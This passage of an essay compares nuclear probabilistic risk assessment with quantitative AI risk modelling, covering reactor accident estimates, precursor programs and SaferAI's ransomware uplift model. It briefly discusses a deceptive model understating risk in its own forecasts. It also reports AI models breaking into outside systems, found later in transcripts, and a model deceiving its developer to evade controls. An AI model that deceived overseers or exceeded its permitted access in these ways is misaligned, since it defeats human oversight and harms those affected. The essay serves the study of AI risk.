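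The models also share sources. Brothers discusses a case in which ten weather forecasters start from a 50% chance of rain and each raise it to 55%. If each has independent data, the combined probability should be nearly 90%, but if they all read the same chart, it should stay near 55%. If the correlation of 0.77 found earlier between different models' forecasting errors applies here, AIRO's four models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

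A more serious problem arises if a model's forecast depends on the danger it is supposed to measure, because a low forecast is then least reliable when the risk is greatest. Suppose an analyst thinks a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and expects a deceptive model to always forecast a low risk and an honest one to do so half the time. A low forecast should then raise the analyst's probability of deception to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%. There is no evidence that AIRO's models understate risk in this way.

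### What new evidence changes

According to the NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), expert elicitation aims to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views. It can do this well, recording specialists' unwritten knowledge in a form others can check and showing where they disagree and why. A larger panel gives a better estimate of what specialists think, but it adds no observations of pipes or attackers.

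Suppose the reactors in the two-expert example run for 10,000 reactor-years without a break. The probability of that record is about one in 22,000 under the first expert's figure of 10^-3 and 99.9% under the second expert's. An analyst who began with equal confidence in both should cut the estimate from 5 × 10^-4 to about 1.5 × 10^-7, a larger change than any further round of questionnaires could have justified.

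Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) revised the NRC's pipe-break estimates in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, updating the rates of cracks and leaks with records from 2005 to mid-2024. The estimated frequencies of large breaks fell at least tenfold, which the team attributes to better materials, water chemistry and inspection. However, the team derived the probability that a crack or leak grows into a large break from the original panel's 2004 judgments, so the new figures do not independently confirm the old ones.

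AI risk analysts could divide their questions in the same way. Testers can measure how often a filter misses a harmful request, so asking a panel to guess that rate would repeat the mistake with the pump seals. Experts would be more useful estimating quantities that no one can test, such as how many people would attempt an attack if AI made it easier, and describing what observations would change their minds.

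## Missing scenarios and the record of nuclear estimates

An expert panel can estimate the probability of a scenario only if somebody has thought to ask about it. Elicitation therefore cannot establish the sixth premise of the inference, that the list of scenarios is nearly complete. Completeness is also part of the definition of risk. The National Research Council writes Kaplan and Garrick's set of triplets with a subscript c for "complete", meaning that the set includes at least all the important scenarios.

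The true accident frequency is a sum:

true frequency = listed scenarios + missing scenarios

Missing scenarios can only add to the true frequency, so a PRA total is a lower bound if the figures for the listed scenarios are accurate. Suppose analysts list scenarios that add up to one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years and overlook one that happens once in 5,000. The true frequency is then one in 4,000, and better pump data would not reveal the error. The listed figures can also be too high. Rasmussen's team treated partly working systems as failed, so its total could have been too high even with scenarios missing.

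### Accidents that nobody listed

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will always produce accidents nobody foresaw. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Sooner or later, several small failures, each harmless alone, combine. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device brings new connections.

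Leveson makes the stronger claim that an accident can happen without any part failing, as with the Mars lander. Another of her examples in *Engineering a Safer World* is a computer-controlled chemical reactor. The programmers were told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a warning of low oil in a gearbox just after it had added catalyst and before it had turned up the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and left the cooling low, as instructed, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents.

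Practitioners reply that trees can represent such accidents. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) pointed out that event trees and fault trees are just a way of applying logic, and that the Reactor Safety Study had found some important combinations of failures. They considered a mathematically complete list of scenarios impossible, and saw the practical question as whether the missing ones could double the risk.

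PRAs also improve as analysts learn. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that analysts developed detailed fire models after the Browns Ferry fire, and that they began to study the risk during shutdown after French analysts found that it could, in some conditions, be comparable to the risk at full power.

This is a fair defense of the method, but it gives little reason to trust any particular total. Analysts had been leaving out a scenario as likely as all the full-power accidents together, and including it would double the estimate. The reply to Leveson has another problem, which is that an analyst who thought of the badly timed oil warning would probably have the program corrected instead of estimating how often the accident would happen, so the interactions that remain in a plant tend to be the ones nobody has thought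 of.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

A missing scenario is one of many possible mistakes in a risk analysis. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that covers all of them. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the analysts' argument is sound. The analysts have estimated P(X | A), but the probability of the catastrophe is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

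In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The reader's probability should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones do.

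The correction matters much more for low estimates of reactor risk than for high ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a PRA has a 10% chance of being seriously flawed, and that the true core damage frequency is 10^-4 if it is. An estimate of 10^-6 should then rise elevenfold, to about 1.1 × 10^-5, while an estimate of 5 × 10^-5 should rise by only 10%, to 5.5 × 10^-5.

One objection is that an unknown error could just as easily make the true risk lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but an estimate very close to zero has far more room to rise than to fall. They also respond to the complaint that doubt can never be removed, pointing out that a second, independent argument reduces it. A harder problem is that P(X | not A), they admit, is usually even more difficult to estimate than the chance of a flaw. The formula therefore gives a good reason to distrust a tiny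 number but little help in choosing a better one. For example, if the flawed PRA conceals a frequency of 10^-5 instead of 10^-4, the corrected figure is 1.9 × 10^-6.

### The Lewis review

Complaints from Congress led the NRC to appoint a group in 1977 to review the Reactor Safety Study. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, chaired the group, and its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study. They judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. But they could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, and they believed the error bounds were "greatly understated."

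Lewis and colleagues found errors in both directions. The team had overstated the risk by giving operators no credit for the kind of improvising the crew at Browns Ferry did, and by often choosing cautious values out of regulatory habit. But it had also understated the risk by dealing inadequately with common-cause failures, and the reviewers doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team believed. Some of the statistics were mistaken. To smooth jumps between categories of radioactive release, the team had added 10% of each category's probability to its neighbors. The reviewers called this "plain wrong", although it had little effect on the results.

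They disagreed among themselves about completeness. Some thought overlooked accidents could raise the total by only a small factor, because several hundred reactor-years of operation should already have produced warning signs of anything worse. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could analyze such a complex system well enough to be confident that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could show.

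EPRI, the research institute of the American electric power industry, agreed with the review on most points, but not with its neutrality on whether the study's estimates were too high or too low. EPRI concluded that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. Like the reviewers, it thought Rasmussen's team had been overconfident, and it judged the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

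The NRC responded on January 18, 1979, when its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the study's Executive Summary. The commission also said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. In its 1975 press release on the study, it had put the chance that someone living near a plant would be fatally injured in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. The commission still supported wider use of PRA and told its staff to use the method to compare accident sequences where the data were good enough.

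In a television discussion soon afterward, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis and Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, each made a point that follows from wide error bounds. Lewis said that reactors were not necessarily less safe than people had thought, but that nobody could be as sure of their safety. Kendall said the uncertainty was now so large that one could not rule out that reactors were unsafe.

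### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island lost its main supply of water to the steam generators. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. A light on the control panel showed that the signal to close had been sent, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument led them to believe that there was too much water in the reactor, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and very little radioactive material escaped.

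The Three Mile Island accident supported the study's ranking of dangers. Rasmussen's team had identified transients, small losses of coolant and human error as important, and the Lewis group had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Robert Bernero of the NRC said in 1983 that risk analysis "had anticipated a TMI-type event" (quoted in Lochbaum 2000, *Failing the Grade*, a critique of PRA for the Union of Concerned Scientists). He thought the nuclear community had paid too much attention to safety goals and too little to such findings. However, the accident did not show that the study's trees covered every reactor. Three Mile Island's design came from a third manufacturer, and neither Surry nor Peach Bottom represented it.

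The accident was evidence that the study's estimate of how often a reactor core would melt was too low, but a single event cannot prove it. Large commercial reactors in the United States had run for about 300 reactor-years by 1978. At the estimated frequency of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was 1.5%. At one in 4,000, the top of the study's range, it was 7%.

The longer American record fits the 1975 estimate better. Siu and colleagues count one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the 1975 estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident in that time is 17%. If EPRI's factor of 12 applied to core melts, the frequency would be one in 240,000 and the chance 1.6%. Most of those reactor-years came after owners had improved their plants in response to the accident, so the comparison favors both the 1975 figure's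 defenders and its critics in the industry.

### Which meltdowns count?

Observed worldwide accident rates are well above most PRA estimates, but they depend on which accidents are counted. The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, lists three significant accidents in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) count the three melted reactors at Fukushima separately, which makes five. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, adds two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Thomas Cochran counted 11 in his 2011 estimate and six in his 2012 estimate, both summarized by Siu and colleagues.

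| Source | Accidents included | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 3 | 18,500 | 1.6 × 10^-4 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | The same, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 15,000 | 3.3 × 10^-4 |
| Cochran, 2012 | Those five and Fermi 1, an American experimental reactor | 6 | 15,400 | 4 × 10^-4 |
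| Raju | The five, two at Saint-Laurent, one at Greifswald | 8 | 15,247 | 5.2 × 10^-4 |
| Cochran, 2011 | Raju's eight and three at experimental or early reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 8 × 10^-4 |

The highest rate is five times the lowest, and the lowest is three times the 1975 estimate. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* points out that most core damage happened in the industry's early years, and much of it at experimental reactors. Excluding the experimental reactors seems right for predicting accidents at commercial plants, as long as the total years of operation exclude them too.

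Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contribute their operating years to the total. That is correct for calculating a rate, but a test of whether the record is compatible with an estimate usually assumes that accidents are independent, and a single tsunami caused these three. Counting Fukushima once is therefore better for this test. At the 1975 estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, one would expect 0.75 melts in 15,000 reactor-years. The chance of three or more independent melts, the total with Fukushima counted once, would be about 4%, and the chance of five or more, the total with it counted as three, about 0.1%. The world record is thus strong evidence against the 1975 figure, though not conclusive.

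Raju tested much lower estimates from the makers of three newer designs, who had given core damage frequencies between 10^-7 and about 7 × 10^-7 per reactor-year. Using a simple model, Raju found about a 4 in 10^24 chance that the true frequency was 10^-7 or less, and says that allowing for steady improvements in safety does not make the estimates credible. But none of the accidents happened in these designs, so the calculation uses a French gas-cooled reactor of the 1960s as evidence about a reactor with entirely different safety systems. The accident record rules out such low frequencies for the reactors it covers. For new designs, the formula from Ord and colleagues is a better reason for doubt.

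Siu and colleagues object to all the worldwide rates on the same grounds, that reactors differ too much, and have changed too much, to be exchangeable. Estimates in recent PRAs for American plants range from about 4 × 10^-6 to 10^-4, averaging about 5 × 10^-5. This average happens to equal the 1975 estimate, though the recent figures include fires, floods and earthquakes, and the plants have changed. A rate based only on American reactors has a 90% range of 10^-5 to 8 × 10^-4, which includes the PRA average.

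The objection is sound, but it assumes that PRAs can measure the differences between plants. Lochbaum describes two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. In the first calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, but a recalculation reduced the ratio to two. The analysts probably introduced most of the original difference. Siu and colleagues also concede that a large difference between PRA estimates and the worldwide rate should prompt analysts to reexamine their models.

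### A tsunami outside the analysis

The initiating events at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were internal to the plant, while Fukushima's was external, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. A tsunami then flooded the plant. It was about 14 meters high, more than twice the height that the owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for. According to Raju, the water disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would have been about 10^-11.

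TEPCO's PRA put the core damage frequency at full power at about 10^-6 per reactor-year, but the National Research Council reports that it covered only internal events. Japan had guidelines for analyzing earthquakes but none yet for tsunamis. TEPCO had also analyzed each reactor separately, so its scenarios for a total loss of power assumed that a neighboring reactor could supply electricity, but the flood cut off the neighboring reactors' power as well.

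An external hazard can easily add more to such a total than everything else combined. As an invented example, suppose a flood of that height comes once in 1,000 years and melts a given core half the time. It would add 5 × 10^-4 core melts per reactor-year, 500 times TEPCO's figure. Such a flood was plausible, though nobody could have known its true frequency. In 869 a tsunami had traveled kilometers inland along the same stretch of coast.

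Defenders of PRA can fairly say that the method did not fail here, because TEPCO had not applied it to tsunamis. The mistake was treating a total that omitted tsunamis as the plant's risk. Other countries had similar gaps. In 2014 the National Research Council found that only a few American plants had PRAs that included external floods. Some analysts have since included many more hazards. The PRA for Leibstadt in Switzerland, for example, covers 26 earthquake events, heavy rain, aircraft crashes and a solar storm. A list that long is much less likely to omit a known hazard, but analysts still estimate the frequencies of the rarest ones from short records or judgment.

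The same tsunami struck Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometers to the south. One of the plant's four outside power lines survived, and the operators used it to keep all the reactors from melting down. A count of meltdowns doesn't distinguish Daini from a plant where nothing happened.

### Scoring near misses

A near miss had also preceded the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling there too. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

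The Lewis group had recommended that the NRC analyze such events with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study, and in 1979 the agency set up a program to do so. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives each event one of two scores. If an initiating event happened, the score is the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what was working at the time. If a part was out of order but was not needed, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage while it was out of order.

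The invented cooling system with two pump trains and one valve illustrates both. If the small pipe break happens, the cooling has a 2 × 10^-4 chance of failing, and that is the event's score. Suppose instead that one pump train is broken for three months and no pipe breaks. The cooling would then fail with probability 0.0101 instead of 0.0002, and the chance of a break in three months is 0.00025. The score is

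(0.0101 − 0.0002) × 0.00025 = 2.5 × 10^-6

A condition of this kind counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. *Final ASP Analysis* (Hunter, 2025) gives a score of 3 × 10^-6 to the failure of a relief valve to open at the South Texas plant in October 2024.

Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. NRC staff screened out 141 and analyzed the other 24, of which nine were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of offsite power, made up about 65% of the total risk from all 74, which a simple count of near misses would not show.

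Adding up the scores and dividing by reactor-years gives another estimate of the core damage frequency. Wheatley and colleagues use this method and find that the frequency at American plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They take the recent figures as support for PRA estimates below 10^-4. This support is only partly independent of those estimates, because the scores also come from PRA models. If a model omits a way for an event to get worse, the score will be too low.

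Precursors can still expose gaps in the models. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the significant precursors at American plants from 2000 to 2010. This does not necessarily mean that the estimated accident frequencies are 30% too low, since a few events can account for most of the risk. But the finding is one of the few measurements of how incomplete a PRA is, and it uses data from precursors rather than meltdowns.

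### Near misses in AI

A comparable record for AI would need to include failures that hurt nobody. For each one, it would list the model version, which safeguards failed and which worked, how long the weakness lasted, and how many requests or runs it affected.

With that information, an analyst could do part of the NRC's calculation. Suppose a faulty update switches off the first of the three safeguards in the earlier example, the input filter, while people make 100 harmful requests. If the model fails to refuse 2% of them and the output filter misses 5% of the harmful answers, the expected number of harmful answers that get out is

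100 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1

compared with 0.001 if the input filter had been working. The event would deserve a score even if no harmful answer got out. To complete the calculation, the analyst would need the probability that such an answer leads to a severe attack, and the available estimates of that rest largely on expert judgment.

Existing databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports. The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, accepts cases of harm and near harm, but most of its material comes from the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning news articles automatically. Both help with the completeness premise, because analysts can find kinds of failure in them that they might not have imagined. Neither can supply a rate, since news stories do not include the number of times a system ran without trouble. The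 stories also rarely identify which other safeguards would have stopped the harm, and a filter that fails for a day without consequences seldom becomes news.

Much of the missing information is in the developers' own logs. Anthropic found most of its models' break-ins into outside systems by searching its transcripts, which an outsider could not have done. One break-in had gone unidentified for seven months. In the 1979 broadcast, Lewis proposed that an independent body review minor reactor incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aircraft accidents, so that the regulator would not be reviewing itself. AI developers mostly still review their own incidents.

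California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Most of its categories cover only incidents that have already caused harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers would not have to report a filter that someone switched off by mistake. The state will publish yearly summaries from 2027, but it will anonymize and combine the incidents, which will make it hard for outsiders to score them individually.

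## Complete AI risk models and the uses of their numbers

Some researchers have built complete AI risk models without waiting for better incident records. They had no tables of failure rates, so they took their probabilities from other sources.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

SaferAI published the most detailed figures in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyberattacks. The method has six steps:

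1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking.
2. Break each scenario into the factors that determine the damage.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how much each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score. Analysts call the increase "uplift."
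6. Combine the estimates with the Monte Carlo method.

The expected damage per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The team used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws from programs that pay outsiders to find them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked, for example, how likely attackers would be to break into a network with help from a model that could solve every task up to a certain point in the ranking. Neither benchmark tests persuasion or negotiation. To estimate how AI would affect the chance that a victim pays a ransom, the team had to use Cybench, partly because it includes cryptography tasks.

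### One ransomware scenario

The paper works through one scenario in full. Groups of about ten criminals attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through an unpatched flaw in software exposed to the internet, copy the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

Nobody has a list of such groups. The team assumed that there are about 700 "affiliates", criminals or groups that rent ransomware from its makers, and that about 200 of them are groups of this size. From industry statistics it estimated that 40% of the 200 attack companies this small, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in this way:

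200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 = 9.3

The team rounded this to 10, with a 90% range of 1 to 40.

The team made three rough estimates of how many attacks a group attempts each year. It got about 150 from the working time of ten people, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the group's presumed need for regular income, and it chose 200. The figure of 350 assumes that each of the ten people carries out three to four successful attacks a year and that one attempt in ten succeeds. But one of the records behind it, for the ransomware LockBit, shows about three victims a year per affiliate, and an affiliate can be a whole group. If the rate applies to each group rather than each person, the same calculation gives about 35 attempts a year.

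An attempt succeeds only if the attackers get through nine uncertain steps, from breaking in to encrypting the files. The team gave each step a probability, based on scattered statistics and its own judgment, and multiplied them:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064

The ranges around these values are wide. For running malicious code on the victim's machines, the 0.5 has a range of 0.2 to 0.9.

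Each successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery and lost business account for $650,000, and the other $165,000 comes from the assumption that 30% of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000. Without AI, the expected damage is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.815 million, or about $104 million a year. Murray and colleagues round the damage per attack to $0.8 million and get $102 million.

They also compared part of this result with a known outcome. If all of the roughly 3,000 people who work as affiliates earned as much as those in the scenario, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. Recorded payments worldwide were $813 million in 2024. This gives some support to the ransom estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage, and the comparison could hide offsetting errors, with the number of attempts set too high and the success rate too low.

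The published values for the effect of AI come from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team prompted to answer as five security specialists. The table multiplies these simulated experts' most likely values in the same way. Four of the nine steps keep their original probabilities because the team did not ask for new estimates where success was already at least 85% likely.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks |
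|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected damage per year | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

By this calculation, AI of late 2025 more than doubles the expected damage. The full Monte Carlo calculation gives a much less definite result. With the same AI, the most likely total is $103 million a year, and the 90% range runs from $9 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. The $103 million is not comparable to the published $102 million without AI, because when distributions are skewed, the most likely value of a product can be far below the product of the most likely values.

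The team assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model. The estimate therefore excludes the effect of filters and trained refusals, but an analyst could add it. If safeguards kept nine in ten attackers from using AI, and those attackers could not switch to an unprotected model, only a tenth of the increase would remain. The expected damage would be $104 million + 0.1 × ($246 million − $104 million), or about $118 million a year.

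### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues also invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a Delphi study of this scenario, and nine took part. Each estimated ten factors at five levels of benchmark difficulty, discussed the estimates with the others online, and then revised them. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges. One expert gave an estimate a third as high as the value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks.

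The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts', differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The human group was small, and Sonnet 4.5, which simulated the experts, was estimating its own usefulness to criminals because its Cybench score defined current AI.

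For the other eight scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, the team estimated uplift using only simulated experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. With late-2025 AI, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing. But the team had left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference, so this result does not show that AI helps with most kinds of cyberattack.

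Expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts explained that current AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall, however, is an artifact of the ranges they gave. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a distribution with the mean

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimate without AI is 10 attackers, with limits of 1 and 40. The mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert also answers 10 but sets the limits at 8 and 12, the mean falls to 10. That is a drop of 26%, although nobody has predicted fewer attackers.

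Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can still help with relative judgments, such as which risks to deal with first.

### A structured search for hazards

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the difficulty of dividing a neural network into parts with failure rates. Fine-tuning or a new release can also change how the network makes decisions, so they compare the problem to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

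Jackson and colleagues' framework, PRA for AI, takes assessors through a list of what the system can do, what it knows, what its tools and surroundings allow, and which parts of society it could affect. Their workshop paper explains that assessors trace harms both forward from the system and backward from the damage. For example, an assessor might start with a model's knowledge of chemistry and ask what changes if it can also order supplies online, or start with a poisoned water supply and ask what an attacker would have needed. Assessors consider what an incompetent system could get wrong as well as what a capable one could do.

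This search produces a more complete list of scenarios than choosing nine familiar kinds of attack. But according to Murray and colleagues, it can produce an overwhelming number of them.

For each scenario, assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity and write down their evidence and assumptions. Murray and colleagues give the framework's formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

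If an assessor puts these probabilities in the bands 0.1 to 1, 0.001 to 0.01, and 0.01 to 0.1, their product lies between 10^-6 and 10^-3, a factor of 1,000. The bands show how uncertain the estimate is, and the written reasons let someone else challenge it, but neither reduces the uncertainty.

### A network for judging thresholds

AI companies have published thresholds at which a model's abilities would call for stronger safeguards. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that the thresholds for cyberattacks generally lack probabilities and often depend on vague words such as "meaningful." A few include numbers. The company Magic, for example, refers to a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks for an expert.

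Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to judge whether a threshold has been crossed. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it.

In an invented example, a new model has a 50% chance of being able to write phishing messages as well as an expert. The probability of a sharp rise in successful phishing is 60% if it can and 20% if it can't, which gives 40% overall. If a test shows that the model has the ability, the probability of a sharp rise increases to 60%. A regulator who had set a limit of 50% for that probability would conclude that the model had exceeded it. The calculation also works backward. If phishing rises sharply before anyone has tested the model, the probability that it has the ability increases from 50% to 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

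Data exist for some of the inputs to such a network. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated, personalized phishing messages had a click rate of 54%, about the same as messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. They also cite an industry count of 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier. But the earlier count predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so the comparison does not show how much of the increase came from AI. Experts would have to supply most numbers like the 60% and 20% in the example.

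The table shows where each approach gets its numbers.

| Approach | Measured inputs | Judged inputs | In place of component failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyberattack scenarios | Benchmark scores, some data on victims and costs | Attackers, attempts, success of each step, uplift | Estimates of each attack step's success, given a benchmark score |
| PRA for AI | Test results, records of comparable systems | Which hazards matter, how harm spreads | Broad bands of likelihood and severity |
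| Bayesian network | Test results, attack counts | Most links between variables | Tables of conditional probabilities |

### Correlated steps and missing outcomes

Attack steps can succeed together, just as safeguards can fail together. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with an average 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Now suppose a new AI model is equally likely to give every step a 90% chance of success or to leave every step at 10%. Each step still averages 50%, but the attack's chance of success is about 30%.

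Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume their factors are independent, although AI abilities tend to improve together. Estimating every correlation is rarely practical, since even ten factors have 45 pairs. SaferAI's team addresses part of the problem by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Each of its Monte Carlo draws also takes all its values from one expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about every step, the whole draw is too.

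The experts at the workshop thought many AI risk models give only lower bounds, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. But SaferAI's figures for the scenarios it covered may be too high, because they leave out safeguards and any improvement in companies' defenses.

The inputs also go out of date quickly. In the data SaferAI's team collected, the average ransom paid to LockBit affiliates fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2025, and companies' average recovery costs nearly halved. Developers have replaced the AI models of late 2025 several times since then. Workshop participants generally thought that analysts should update a risk model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, and not just on fixed dates.

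The most serious gap is the lack of outcomes to check the results against. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual factors instead. Developers already run studies that measure how much AI helps novice hackers with a task, and an analyst could compare those measurements with the experts' predictions. Such studies test the estimates for amateurs well, but nobody can run a realistic one with a state's intelligence service or with an AI model that does not exist yet.

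### Rankings and totals

Relative results can be more reliable than totals because shared errors cancel out. If there are 30 ransomware groups instead of the 10 a model assumes, the expected damage triples both with and without AI, but the ratio between the two stays the same.

Nuclear regulators rely on such comparisons. Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, a plant owner can use a PRA to support a request to change the plant. The change must still comply with the regulations, keep several layers of protection and preserve safety margins. The NRC treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per reactor-year as very small. It also considers the plant's total core damage frequency, but the fixed design requirements still apply if that estimate is wrong. AI developers have few comparable requirements to limit the harm from a mistaken estimate.

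A PRA also ranks a plant's weak points, but the ransomware calculation is poor at this kind of ranking. In the cooling example, a third pump train helped and a fourth hardly did, because the fault tree combined AND and OR gates. The ransomware calculation only multiplies, so halving any factor halves the total. This gives no reason to prefer one defense to another until someone estimates what each would cost.

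A complete risk model can rank its factors by how much AI changes them. SaferAI's team does this with Shapley values, a way of dividing a change fairly among its causes. When factors multiply, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of its increase. With the most likely values for AI of late 2025, this method attributes 57% of the change to the probability of success and 21% to the number of groups. But if the simulated experts' figure of 12 groups were 70% too low, the right number would be 40, and the number of groups would be the largest cause. Rankings are more reliable than totals only when errors affect all the ranked items alike.

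Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give different estimates of yearly damage and still identify the same protective measure as the most effective. They consider such agreement a good sign, but it is a weaker one if the same experts or the same AI model supplied the numbers for both.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It commits signatories to model and estimate the most serious risks with "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code does not define these methods, and specialists have not agreed on what they are. Developers may give a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number.

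California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines these by the size of their consequences (Kaplan and Garrick's x), as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage in one incident, but sets no limit on their probability (p).

Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 5 in words, as "very low". One reader might take that to mean one in 100 and another one in a million. A numerical estimate would expose the disagreement, and Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually set limits on expected harm.

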